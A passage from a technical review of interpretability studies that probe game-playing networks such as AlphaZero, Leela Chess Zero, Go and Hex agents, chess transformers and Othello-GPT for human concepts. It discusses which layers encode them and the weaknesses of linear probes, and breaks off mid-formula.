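To label mate threats, a program tries every move the opponent could make if the side to move passed, looking for checkmate. AlphaZero's network processes the position once, without explicitly trying these moves. The probes still predicted mate threats from the network with high accuracy, without any search. The score kept rising throughout the network, whereas for most concepts it levelled off halfway.

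McGrath and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the network looks at least one move ahead. The way AlphaZero trains gives a reason to expect this. The part of the training loss that applies to the policy head is

−Σₐ πₐ log pₐ

where pₐ is the probability that the network gives to move a, and πₐ is the probability from the tree search. The search explores what happens after each move, so a network that anticipates some of those consequences can match its results better. The mate-threat concept also concerns the opponent's moves, which suggests that the network computes more than its own options.

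Other results show this computation building up over several blocks. The scores for check and for being able to capture the queen rise over the first few blocks, as expected from the network's structure. Each block has two convolutions, and each convolution carries information only one square further, so the network needs three or four blocks to connect a bishop in one corner with a king in the opposite one. The researchers also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks the activations down into recurring patterns without using concept labels. One pattern in the first block marked diagonal moves of up to three squares, and later blocks extended them. Another, in block 3, counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square.

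A high probe score alone does not prove that the network calculates the results of moves. Mate threats often involve a queen close to an exposed king, and a network could detect many of these positions without calculating what follows. McGrath and colleagues wrote more cautiously in 2022 that some one-step planning is "arguably encoded".

Later work on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project modelled on AlphaZero, provides stronger evidence. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a 15-layer transformer from that project, again without search. Their probe predicted the move the player would make after the current move and the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy. Unlike the linear probes described so far, it scored pairs of squares by multiplying their activations together. The researchers tested it on about 22,500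 puzzles, chosen from 900,000, that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, so the 92% may not hold in quiet positions. They also supported the probe result with experiments that altered the activations, which AlphaZero's mate-threat result lacks.

A network can also represent the right continuation and still choose the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines 8,648 puzzles that Leela's intermediate layers solve but its final output gets wrong. On these puzzles, the same kind of probe predicted the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that Leela solved.

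### Concepts that fade in later layers

In well-trained networks, r² for Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance scores instead peaks in an early block and then falls steeply. (Imbalance compares the mix of pieces on each side, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight.) For material, the fall appears only after about 100,000 training steps.

McGrath and colleagues offer two explanations for why a linear probe's score can fall in later blocks. The network may use the information in an early calculation and then discard it, or it may keep it in a nonlinear form that a linear probe cannot extract. Suppose an early block has an activation equal to the total value of the threats, T, and a later block replaces it with 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵀ). T is still recoverable from the new number, but large values of T now give almost the same number, so a weighted sum predicts T badly. If the later block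 instead records only whether T is above 5, no probe can distinguish a T of 6 from a T of 10. A linear probe's score would fall in both cases. Success with a nonlinear probe would show that the network had kept the information in a nonlinear form, though failure would not prove that the information was gone.

A third possibility is that the network replaces Stockfish's valuation with its own. The results for material support this reading. Stockfish's material score, which depends on the phase of the game and other details of the position, becomes harder to predict in later blocks, while the difference in simple piece values becomes easier to predict. The later blocks evidently still encode which side is ahead in material, so the drop in predictability for Stockfish's score may reflect a difference in how AlphaZero and Stockfish value the pieces in a particular position.

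A researcher who probed only the last block would have missed much of this information. McGrath and colleagues warn that the common practice of visualising only a network's final layer has the same weakness.

### Concepts that are never readable, or always are

Probes did poorly at every depth and checkpoint on the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as the player's only bishop. A few other concepts also stayed near zero throughout, and a disproportionate number of the low-scoring ones involved pawns. The sparsity penalty may have caused these failures, because pawns are numerous and a probe needs many weights to count them. The low scores therefore do not show that AlphaZero ignores pawn structure.

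Other grids are uniformly high and give no information about learning. For example, a probe can work out one side's material from the raw board, so it scores well on every block of every checkpoint, including the untrained one.

A grid can also make a simple concept look like one the network had to learn. A weighted sum of the raw board identifies the bishop pair almost perfectly, yet *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* cites it as a concept that is clearest in AlphaZero's middle to late blocks near the end of training. As with the difference in material, the penalty probably explains the contradiction, because the sum needs weights on all 64 squares. If later blocks gather the count of bishops into a few activations, a probe on those activations needs far less weight. Training would then have made the representation of the bishop pair more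 compact without adding any information about it.

### What the probe's mistakes revealed

McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where a probe was most wrong. They took the probe for Stockfish's total score at block 10 of the final network and examined the 0.05% of the 30,000 test positions, about 15, where its squared error was largest. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12, White could take Black's queen.

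Most of these positions occur midway through a queen exchange. Suppose Black's queen has just captured White's and White can recapture. Stockfish's evaluation function counts the pieces on the board, so it scores White as a queen down even though the recapture will restore the balance. This doesn't weaken Stockfish's play, because its search continues through a series of captures before applying the function. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network benefits from taking the recapture into account. The researchers suggest that the probe's estimates were too high for White because the activations already reflected the coming capture.

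These predictions count as errors because the probe was fitted to reproduce Stockfish's score, but they are more accurate evaluations of the positions than the labels are. This was the first combination of concept, block and checkpoint the researchers tried, and they did not adjust the cut-off for "worst", so they did not cherry-pick the example. The activations for these positions also clustered together, which suggests that the network processes them similarly.

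Twelve positions is still a small sample, and the probe's error could have another explanation. AlphaZero's input includes the previous seven half-moves, and White still had a queen in the most recent of these. A probe that drew partly on the earlier positions would also overrate White, even if the network did not represent the possible recapture. A useful control would test positions where White has just lost a queen and *cannot* take Black's. If the probe rates those correctly, the available recapture is the better explanation.

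Errors can be useful in this way when a concept involves judgement. For a factual concept, such as whether both sides have a rook or queen on the same open file, a mistake more likely means that the probe or the network has missed something. In either case, a researcher can sort the positions by error, look for what the worst ones have in common, and write a new label for it. The researcher then needs to test the new concept on fresh positions, since any small group will have something in common by chance.

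### Predicting the value output from concepts

In a separate analysis, McGrath and colleagues asked how human concepts relate to the value head's forecast of the result. This analysis uses no activations from any layer. It runs from concepts to the network's output, whereas a probe runs from activations to a concept. The model is

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

where c is a list of concept values for a position, and v̂ estimates the value head's output. The tanh function keeps the estimate between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The researchers fitted the weights separately for each checkpoint, using 100,000 positions and minimising the average absolute error.

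The first five concepts were the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Dividing each concept's weight by the pawn weight gives that piece's value in pawns. After about 128,000 training steps, these values had settled close to those taught to beginners, although AlphaZero was never given any piece values.

A second version used six of Stockfish's scores: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. The researchers divided each score by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. If the weights were 0.8 for material and 0.2 for king safety, for example, a player one standard deviation ahead in material and two behind in king safety would get tanh(0.8 − 0.4) ≈ 0.38, a moderately favourable forecast.

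Material dominated early in training. In the 2021 version, it began to matter at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed at 32,000. The 2022 analysis by McGrath and colleagues used three training runs and found some effects earlier. The weights for material and space differed significantly from zero by 2,000 steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility became significant only after 8,000 steps and rose substantially from 32,000, about when probes began to predict many concepts well. The importance of king safety after 32,000 steps agrees with what Kramnik noticed in the games.

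These weights describe how the value output varies with the concepts, not how the network calculates it. If two concepts usually occur together, the regression may assign one of them weight that belongs to the other. All the weights can also grow because the value head's predictions become more extreme, so their relative sizes are more informative than a rise in any one of them.

The regression also shows that a concept can become harder to decode in later blocks and still be closely related to the network's output. Stockfish's material score is one example. It was the most important concept early in training and remained a strong predictor. Imbalance also fades in later blocks, but it had almost no weight in the regression and probes could not predict it from the last block, so McGrath and colleagues suggest that it plays no direct part in evaluating positions.

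### What later chess studies confirmed or changed

AlphaZero's weights are not public, so other researchers cannot repeat the study exactly. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) used open networks from the Leela project that have almost the same 20-block architecture. They probed 12 checkpoints for eight concepts, with random labels as a control, and reported a "striking similarity" to the AlphaZero grids. The networks came to represent check first, then threats to either queen. Pawn concepts were stronger in earlier blocks. Hammersborg and Strümke compared the results by eye, and they could not match the checkpoints to AlphaZero's training steps because the two reflected different numbers of games. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the main patterns were specific to DeepMind's system.

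Later studies weaken the case for a link between how easily concepts can be decoded and how well a network plays. In AlphaZero, the two rose together during training. Jiao and colleagues separated them in Maia-2 by changing only the player rating given to the network. On positions chosen because a higher rating improves the network's move, Maia-2 found the best move 14% of the time at ratings below 1200 and 89% at 1800 to 1999. Average probe accuracy stayed at about 96% throughout. Better play therefore does not require the concepts they measured to become easier to decode, though they did not measure planning over several moves, which might behave differently.

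The layer where a concept appears in a what-when-where plot may depend on more than the network's weights. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* reports an experiment on Maia-3, a later network that also takes a rating as input. The experiment switched off attention heads, the components that move information between squares, one at a time. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth of the heads that affected a fork increased by 0.5 to 0.9 layers, in a network with eight layers. AlphaZero has no rating input, but a map of where one network processes a concept may not apply to every way of using that network.

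In the later blocks, most of the patterns that the AlphaZero study found without labels remained unexplained. Researchers have since made progress with other methods that do not start from a list of concepts. *Chessformer* describes a tool that splits Maia-3's activations into many features, many of which correspond to forks and pins on particular squares. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* takes up the question McGrath and colleagues ended with, and searches AlphaZero for chess concepts that people do not yet have.

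## Which layers hold which concepts in Go, Hex and a chess transformer

In AlphaZero's chess network, probe scores for most concepts rise through the first ten blocks and then level off. Studies of other networks report sharper differences between layers. In Go, probes work best on early layers for simple board patterns and on later layers for reviewers' vocabulary. In Hex, the layer where probes detect a pattern best depends on whether using the pattern would win the game immediately. In a chess transformer, probes detect strategic themes best in early layers and less accurately after that.

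### Go: board patterns early, reviewers' words later

The two Go networks differ in their input as well as their training. The imitation network receives seven 19-by-19 grids. Six show where the stones are, sorted by colour and number of liberties, and the seventh holds information about *ko*. ELF OpenGo receives 17 grids, which include part of the game's history.

To find where each network represents a concept, Tomlin and colleagues counted how often each layer gave the highest AUC across the ten folds. Probes for the four patterns defined by rules (walls, cuts, eyes and ladders) did best in early layers, with an average AUC of 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for ELF OpenGo. Probes for the 30 words from reviewers' comments averaged only 0.68 and 0.70, and most did best in the middle to late layers. In ELF OpenGo, their AUC fell again in the final layers.

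| Word in the comment | Meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| *pincer* | attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| *joseki* | standard local sequence of moves | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| *ko* | repeating sequence of captures | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| *atari* | threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| *sente* | initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| *force* | require an immediate reply | 0.58 | 0.58 |

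The three most predictable words, *pincer*, *joseki* and *fuseki*, mostly concern the opening, so a probe can predict them partly by detecting how few stones are on the board. The labels for *force* are noisier because it is also an everyday word.

The two networks' scores have a correlation of 0.97. Much of this may come from how reviewers use the words, because the probes for both networks use the same positions and noisy labels. A word that reviewers use inconsistently will score badly on any network, and one that they use only in the opening will score well on most. The correlation could also mean that different training methods lead to similar concepts.

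The differences are small, but ELF OpenGo scores higher than the imitation network on 24 of the 30 words and lower on two. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that ELF OpenGo's input may explain some of the larger gaps. This is plausible for *ko*, because recent positions can show stones being captured back and forth. It is less convincing for *atari*. A group in atari has exactly one liberty, and the imitation network's input already sorts stones by their liberties, yet its score is lower. The input also doesn't explain the gap for "overplay", an overly aggressive move, which scores 0.64 on the imitation network and 0.70 on ELF OpenGo. The researchers mention playing strength as another possible cause. This fits the results for ladders, which were the hardest of the four patterns to predict, especially from the imitation network, which often misplayed them.

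Tomlin and colleagues interpret the late peaks for words as a sign that later layers hold high-level abstractions similar to those in the comments, but their comparison changes both the concept and the source of the label. "Wall", "eye" and "cut" appear in both lists, so they would allow a fairer test, which the study does not run. If a probe for comments that mention a wall does best in a later layer than a probe for walls on the board, the difference must come from whatever leads a reviewer to mention a wall, not from walls being an abstract concept.

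Reviewers usually discuss what matters for the move just played or the one the player should have chosen. Both networks learned to select moves, and their later layers are closer to that output. A late layer may therefore predict the word "atari" well because it represents which ataris are urgent. In that case, the late peak would reflect relevance to the next move rather than abstraction. It would also help to know which layers best predict the control words. If "opponents" is most predictable from the same layers as *sente*, the late peak is not specific to Go concepts.

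Counting only the layer with the highest AUC for each word also hides how small the differences between layers can be. A word with an AUC of 0.700 at one layer and 0.702 at a much later one counts as a late concept, although the two layers are practically equal.

### Hex: the same pattern in two places

The main Hex network has eight layers of 512 neurons. Its first layer connects every neuron to every cell, so the design doesn't specify which cells are neighbours, but Lovering and colleagues found that the network learned this. They used dot products to compare each cell's first-layer weights with those of every other cell. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always neighbours.

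Each of the nine Hex templates had a long-term version, where the template stands alone, and a short-term version, where using it wins at once. By the end of training, probes for the long-term versions did best in the middle layers, while those for the short-term versions did best in the final layers. Networks with two and four layers showed the same pattern.

Lovering and colleagues offer two conjectures, which could both be true. One is that short-term concepts need information from more of the board and therefore more layers. A lone bridge can be recognised by checking only four cells, but recognising a winning one requires following a chain from each of its pieces to an edge. The first layer of the Hex network can combine any cells, so distance alone cannot explain the need for more layers, though it could in AlphaZero's chess network. Following a chain may still take several layers,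 because whether a piece is connected to the edge depends on whether its neighbour is.

The other conjecture is that the network represents short-term concepts close to its output because they directly determine the next move. A lone bridge affects the choice of move less directly, and the network can use it in earlier calculations.

The study tests neither conjecture. To separate them, one could probe for a concept that depends on the whole board but has little effect on the next move, such as whether a long chain reaches an edge in a part of the board that no longer matters. A peak in the final layers would favour the depth explanation, and an earlier peak would favour closeness to the output.

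The short-term probes may also be detecting something simpler than the templates, namely an imminent win. All the short-term boards contain a chain that is about to connect two edges. If the negative examples lack such a chain, a probe can succeed by detecting the imminent win, and the value head needs this information whatever pattern produces the win. Lovering and colleagues raise a similar concern about their tests of the agent's play. A researcher could apply the short-term bridge probe to winning boards built from other templates, and if it classifies those as bridges too, it is detecting the win.

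Probes did worse on dead cells, the empty cells that cannot affect the result. A plausible explanation is that AlphaZero's training rewards winning but not winning quickly, so a player in a won position is not penalized for moving into a dead cell. In one endgame from self-play, most available moves had an estimated value above 0.98 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the agent sometimes chose one that did nothing to finish the game. Difficulty is a weaker explanation, because although dead cells are hard to identify in general, they are fairly easy to identify in the templates the study used. People who study Hex use dead cells to narrow down the moves worth considering, but training gave this agent little incentive to represent them.

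### A chess transformer: themes that fade with depth

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* applies logistic regressions to layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of its 18-layer, 270-million-parameter network, using five-fold cross-validation. These probes recognised the six strategic themes with 70–85% accuracy at layers 2 and 5, but only 50–65% at layer 15, where some did no better than guessing. The paper concludes that the early layers represent chess much as people do, while the deeper layers, which produce the strong play, shift towards "alien" representations.

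The fall in accuracy may be real without supporting that conclusion. As with the concepts that fade in AlphaZero, later layers may store the same information in a nonlinear form. The study's small nonlinear probe could in principle have detected this, but it scored even lower than logistic regression. Its formula is

S(R) = sigmoid(v₂ · ReLU(Rᵀv₁ + b₁) + b₂)

where R holds the activations of all the tokens and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If v₁ gives a weight of 1 to the token that the logistic regression reads and 0 to the others, and b₁ is large enough to keep every number positive, the formula reduces to logistic regression. The nonlinear probe's lower score therefore points to a problem with the fitting and says little about how the network stores the themes.

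Another possible explanation is that the probe predicts themes from the candidate move. The network's input is a position followed by a candidate move, and the logistic regression reads the activations at the move's token. Two of the themes are "advancement of the a, b and c pawns" and "advancement of the f, g and h pawns". If the best move in such a position is often to advance one of those pawns, the move alone is strong evidence of the theme. An early layer would then make the theme easy to predict simply because it still contains the identity of the move. Later layers could replace that with an estimate of how good the move is, and the probe's accuracy would fall even if the network had never represented the theme. A probe that receives only the move would test this, but the study reports no such baseline, and none for the raw board or an untrained network.

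Evidence from another chess network also counts against the word "alien". *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* feeds each layer of a Leela Chess Zero network into the policy head to see which move that layer favours. The playing strength of these moves rises from 1117 to 2268 Elo over the last three of the 15 layers. Late layers also increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, as measured by Stockfish. Human concepts can therefore describe what changes in the layers where a network becomes strong. However, the study measured preferences between moves rather than how easily a probe can decode a concept, and Leela may differ from the other transformer.

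### The drop on Chess960

The study also fitted probes to ordinary chess positions and tested them on its new Chess960 positions. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two probes. The "concept vector" is a weighted sum that should score positions with a theme higher than positions without it.

| Theme | Concept vector, ordinary chess | Concept vector, Chess960 | Logistic regression, ordinary chess | Logistic regression, Chess960 |
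|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| a, b and c pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| f, g and h pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 77.2 | 70.4 |
| Centre control | 77.2 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 69.2 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 63.3 |
| Central pawn play | 85.7 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 72.6 |

The drops in the table range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with averages of 8.2 for the concept vector and 7.2 for logistic regression. The study, however, describes the drop as 10–20%.

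The logistic regressions deserve more weight, because the published formula for the concept vector has a flaw. It minimises

λ‖v‖₁ + average of max(0, v · r⁻ − v · r⁺)

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the activations for positions with and without the theme. Neither term can be negative, and both are zero when every weight in v is zero. The best solution to the formula as printed is thus a vector that cannot distinguish any positions. The vectors in the study must depend on where the fitting stopped, or on a constraint that the formula omits.

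The results for individual themes are also imprecise, because each theme has only 40 Chess960 positions. If the test for knight outposts used 40 positive and 40 negative examples, an accuracy of 72.4% would have a standard error of 5 points and a 95% interval from about 62% to 82%, the top of which is nearly the 83.6% measured on ordinary chess. Accuracy fell on all six themes with both probes, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall decline. But there are too few positions to tell whether accuracy fell more for outposts than for centre control.

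The study attributes the decline to the network's reliance on memorised patterns. The network's playing strength drops from about 2750 Elo in ordinary chess to near amateur level in Chess960, so its representations may well be worse there. The probe could also be at fault. In ordinary chess, a probe for outposts may learn to use pawn structures that come from particular openings. This would make the probe less accurate in Chess960 even if the network represented outposts equally well in both games.

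As a check, the study fitted a new logistic regression probe to Chess960 positions. It scored only 58.9% on knight outposts, worse than the 67.9% for the probe fitted to ordinary chess. The study suggests that Chess960 positions are harder for the network to parse. But with five folds, each Chess960 probe had only 32 positive examples to fit 1,024 weights. A much larger Chess960 dataset would be needed to tell a weak representation from a badly fitted probe.

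The test data themselves can also lower a score. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe with a floor, the score that simple inputs allow, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, then tested them on data with a different balance of noise. The probe's r² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data was less informative, not because the representation was worse. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling on the original data and 82% on the new data.

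In chess, how consistently experts apply a theme that depends on judgement limits how well a probe can score on it. Different annotators labelled the ordinary and Chess960 positions. If experts agree less about outposts in unfamiliar positions, every probe will score lower there. Having a second group of experts label both sets would give an estimate of the limit for each.

### Carrying a concept and computing it

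All these studies look for the layer with the highest score, but the network may have computed the concept much earlier. In a network with residual connections, each layer adds an update to the activations it receives:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Δₗ

A probe's weighted sum therefore splits into two parts:

w · hₗ₊₁ = w · hₗ + w · Δₗ

If the update has no effect on the weighted sum, the same probe works equally well on both layers. The later layer *carries* the concept but does not *compute* it. (Some networks also rescale the activations or clip negative values after each addition, so the split is then only approximate.)

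Suppose the accuracy of probes on eight successive layers is 52%, 55%, 58%, 81%, 88%, 90%, 91% and 90%. Accuracy is highest at the seventh layer, but most of the improvement happens at the fourth. The slight advantage of the seventh may be chance, or later layers may have removed other information that interfered with the probe.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) makes this criticism of probing in language models, arguing that picking the best layer confuses where a network stores a concept with where a probe can best recover it. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), also on language models, therefore follows how a concept forms in the layers around its peak. Picking the best layer is reasonable when the aim is only to read a concept accurately. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which studies how Othello-GPT's activations respond to rule violations, reads them after layer 5 of 8 because accuracy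 is high there, but this does not imply that layer 5 computes the board state.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a concept's "belief point" as the layer where the average probe score for positive examples rises most from one layer to the next. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, this was layer 22 for toxic text and layer 14 for truthfulness. In Llama-3.2-1B, it was layer 14 for toxic text and layer 1 for truthfulness, so a concept's location in one network is a poor guide to its location in another. A layer that makes all activations larger can also raise the average score, so for a game network it would be safer to track the gap between positive and negative examples, divided by the spread of the scores.

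Another approach is to probe the update Δₗ alone, as *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) does. This excludes most of the information carried over from earlier layers. But a layer that erases a concept does so by subtracting it, so its update would also predict the concept well. A high score therefore shows that the layer's contribution depends on the concept, but not whether the layer adds or removes it.

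None of the Go, Hex or chess transformer studies used these measures. The chess transformer study could not have found where accuracy rises most steeply, because accuracy was already high at layer 2, the first layer it examined. Its results show where the themes become harder to read but can't show where they arise.

A network can also compute a concept across several layers. When *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* removed attention heads from Maia-3, one head in layer 2 contributed about equally to forks at every player rating. Two heads in layers 5 and 7 contributed four to eight times more to knight forks at the highest rating than at the lowest, and together accounted for 30% of the total effect there. A probe that peaks at layer 5 would not by itself reveal the contributions from layers 2 and 7.

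### Where the results agree and conflict

The Go and Hex results are both consistent with early and middle layers making it easy to read what is on the board, such as a wall or a lone bridge, and later layers making it easy to read what matters for the next move. Comments in Go and winning connections in Hex both pick out features that are relevant to play. AlphaZero's chess network gives some support, since scores for mate threats keep rising through its last blocks. Lovering and colleagues saw a similar division in the chess results, with check represented in later layers than material imbalance, but they based this on an informal reading of the plots.

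The chess transformer fits this pattern less well. Its themes, like the Go terms, come from human judgement and concern good moves, but probe accuracy for them peaks in early layers. Its input includes the candidate move, which could explain the difference, but nobody has tested this. Not all chess transformers show the later decline in accuracy. In Maia-2, Jiao and colleagues found an average accuracy of 96.0% after the first of two transformer blocks and 95.9% after the second. Their much larger samples make these averages more precise. However, two blocks leave little room for a decline, and the concepts Jiao and colleagues probed are facts about the board, not strategic themes.

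These studies use different games, networks and labels, which makes their results hard to compare. A better test would label the same chess positions in two ways, by whether a fork is available and by whether the fork is the best move, and fit a probe for each label to every layer of one network. If a concept's relevance to the next move determines the layer where it appears, accuracy should peak in a later layer for the second label than for the first.

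## Why a linear probe can miss a concept the network has

A linear probe can score badly on a concept that the network represents almost perfectly. The clearest case is Othello-GPT, where the linear probes of Li and colleagues for black, white and empty squares never had an error rate below 20%, while a probe with a hidden layer reached 1.7%. The second probe had this form:

p = softmax(W₁ · ReLU(W₂ · x))

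Here x is the list of activations, W₂ computes weighted sums of them, ReLU replaces negative sums with zero, and W₁ combines the results into a score for each of the three states. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not use a simple linear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg kept the probe linear but changed the labels. They labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. On the same network, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75.0% with "black", "white" and "empty".

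### Colour as a product of two features

Whether a black disc counts as "mine" depends on whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. There are four cases:

| Owner of the disc | Player to move | m | t | Colour |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Player to move | Black | 1 | 1 | black |
| Opponent | White | −1 | −1 | black |
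| Player to move | White | 1 | −1 | white |
| Opponent | Black | −1 | 1 | white |

The disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe that reads m and t can only add them up, so its scores are:

- black: w₁ + w₂ + b and −w₁ − w₂ + b
- white: w₁ − w₂ + b and −w₁ + w₂ + b

The scores of the two black cases add up to 2b, and so do the scores of the two white cases. No weights can put both black cases above zero and both white cases below zero, because 2b would then have to be both positive and negative. A linear probe on the raw chess board fails for the same reason when it has to tell whether a rook and the enemy king are on the same file.

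A probe with one hidden layer can solve the problem, because the sum max(0, m + t) + max(0, −m − t) is 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one. A linear probe would also work if fitted only to positions with Black to move, because "mine" then means "black". With White to move, it would need the opposite weights. Li and colleagues fitted one probe to both kinds of position, so the two sets pulled its weights in opposite directions.

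The rules of Othello are simpler to apply using ownership than colour. A move is legal if it traps some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, whichever colour the player has. A network that tracks "mine" and "yours" can therefore apply one rule on every turn, instead of separate versions for Black and White. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's. This suggests that the network represents ownership from the start rather than converting colours into it later.

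AlphaZero's input also shows the board from the perspective of the player to move, so a label such as "White has a threat" would cause the same problem in chess as in Othello. Researchers can avoid this by defining labels relative to the player to move, as McGrath and colleagues did for the bishop pair.

### How much a colour probe can get right

A probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time, close to the 75% that Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg report for colour. The best linear probe of Li and colleagues did slightly better, so the 76% is an illustration rather than a strict limit. Their probe may have done better because whose turn it is gives a weak clue to colour. A player who has just moved has added one disc and flipped at least one more, so that player's colour is likely to be more common on the board. If the player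 who just moved owned 55% of the discs on average, a probe that used only this clue to guess colour would be right on about 79% of all squares.

For a more careful comparison, Garg gave a set of statistical models a summary of the moves that recorded, for each square, whether anyone had played there, which player had, and how long ago. This is in effect the board as it would look if discs never flipped. A linear model given this summary predicted colours with 76% accuracy, and the best nonlinear model reached 80%. Garg's linear probe on Othello-GPT scored 74.5%, no better than the linear model that had only the summary.

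For ownership, by contrast, the summary without flips supports an accuracy of 81%, while the linear probe reached 98.6%, closing about 92% of the gap to a perfect score. Flips are the hard part of tracking an Othello board, and the probe could have read their effects this accurately only if the network had already worked them out.

### Rejecting the label or rejecting the concept

The original result about colour still stands, since linear probes do fail on black and white. But this failure doesn't show that the network has no linear representation of the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg call the danger here "projecting our preconceptions", because a person looking at an Othello board would naturally describe it in terms of black and white pieces.

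They illustrate the wider problem with a network that calculates gravity. Newton's law uses the square of the distance between two objects, so such a network might hold the squared distance, d², in a single activation. It then represents distance linearly only if one treats d², rather than d, as the natural quantity. Choosing the wrong label can lower a linear probe's r² slightly or reduce it to zero. If d is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a linear probe that reads d² can still predict d with an r² of 0.94. If the concept is a signed quantity spread evenly between −1 and 1, a linear probe that reads its square has an r² of zero, because the square contains no information about the sign.

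When a probe scores badly, a researcher can redefine the concept from the player's point of view, fit separate probes for different turns or phases of the game, or split a combined concept into its parts. The researcher then needs to test the definition that scores best on new positions.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) later confirmed that the network represents the board linearly, and reports that changing this representation affects the network's moves at certain layers. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests whether the network holds a second linear copy of the board. The study fitted a linear probe for each square after layer 5, with 99.4% accuracy, then removed from the activations the two directions that this probe used to tell the three states apart. A new probe fitted to the remaining activations scored 33%, a result presented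 in the study as proof that the representation is unique.

That figure is hard to interpret because random guessing among three states gives 33%, but always guessing "empty" should give about 53% if the test games resemble those of Li and colleagues. Either the study averaged its accuracy over the three states, or the second probe failed to learn even the most common answer. In the first case, the result is good evidence against a second linear copy, but it does not rule out a nonlinear one.

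Probes trained on the right labels can also be accurate but miss part of how the network represents the board. A separate probe for each of the 64 squares treats "mine on C4" and "mine on C5" as unrelated. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and colours are distinct concepts. The network might build "mine on C4" by combining a general code for "mine" with a code for C4, and 64 separate probes could all score 99% without revealing this.

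### A re-examination without labels

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) used a method that does not require anyone to label the squares. Their main objections to trained probes were that a probe can rely on accidental correlations and that a set of separate probes does not show how the network arranges the whole board.

Researchers trained seven language models on Othello moves, including GPT-2, T5, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, each model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. Error rates were higher, from 2.8% to 6.2%, when the models had to produce two moves in a row.

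The researchers then compared the models in pairs. They fed both models the same partial games, recorded the activations of each model's final layer, and looked for a linear mapping W that turned one model's activations into the other's:

minimise ‖W F₁ − F₂‖

F₁ and F₂ are the two sets of activations. In the supervised version, the researchers used 1,000 games to pair activations from the same point in the same game. In the unsupervised version, they had no matched pairs, so they first fitted a mapping that made the two sets hard for a third network to distinguish, then refined it. A high similarity after the mapping means the two models arrange game positions in nearly the same way.

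Yuan and Søgaard report up to 99% accuracy for the unsupervised version and high similarity between the models' board features. They consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probe results. The results show that the Othello findings were not limited to one small network. The unsupervised version also avoids the labelling problem, because nobody chose between "black" and "mine".

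It is less clear that the models share a representation of the board. The comparison uses the final layer, where each model is about to output its next move, and all the models have learned to output the same legal moves. Two models could have similar final layers because they output the same moves, even if they compute them differently. A probe that reads the state of every square from a middle layer is more direct evidence that a model represents the board. The two methods work best together because the probe shows what one network represents and the alignment shows how similar that representation is in others.

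### Rare squares and the L1 penalty

A probe can also miss a concept even when the labels are right. AlphaZero's layers keep the shape of the board, so the same information can appear in a different activation depending on where a piece stands. McGrath and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one channel is positive on the square of an enemy queen that can be captured and zero everywhere else. Adding up the channel's 64 activations would detect every possible capture. A probe with an L1 penalty may give weight only to the squares where queens are most often captured and miss captures on the others.

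The study's formula for yes-or-no concepts shows how rare a square has to be. Suppose the channel's activation is a when the queen can be captured on a certain square, which happens in a share f of the training positions. For each of those positions, increasing the square's weight reduces the squared error at a rate of 2a p(1 − p)², where p is the probe's current probability of "yes". This rate is highest when p is one third, where it equals 8a/27. Averaged over all positions, the weight can therefore reduce the loss at a rate of at most

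(8/27) × a × f

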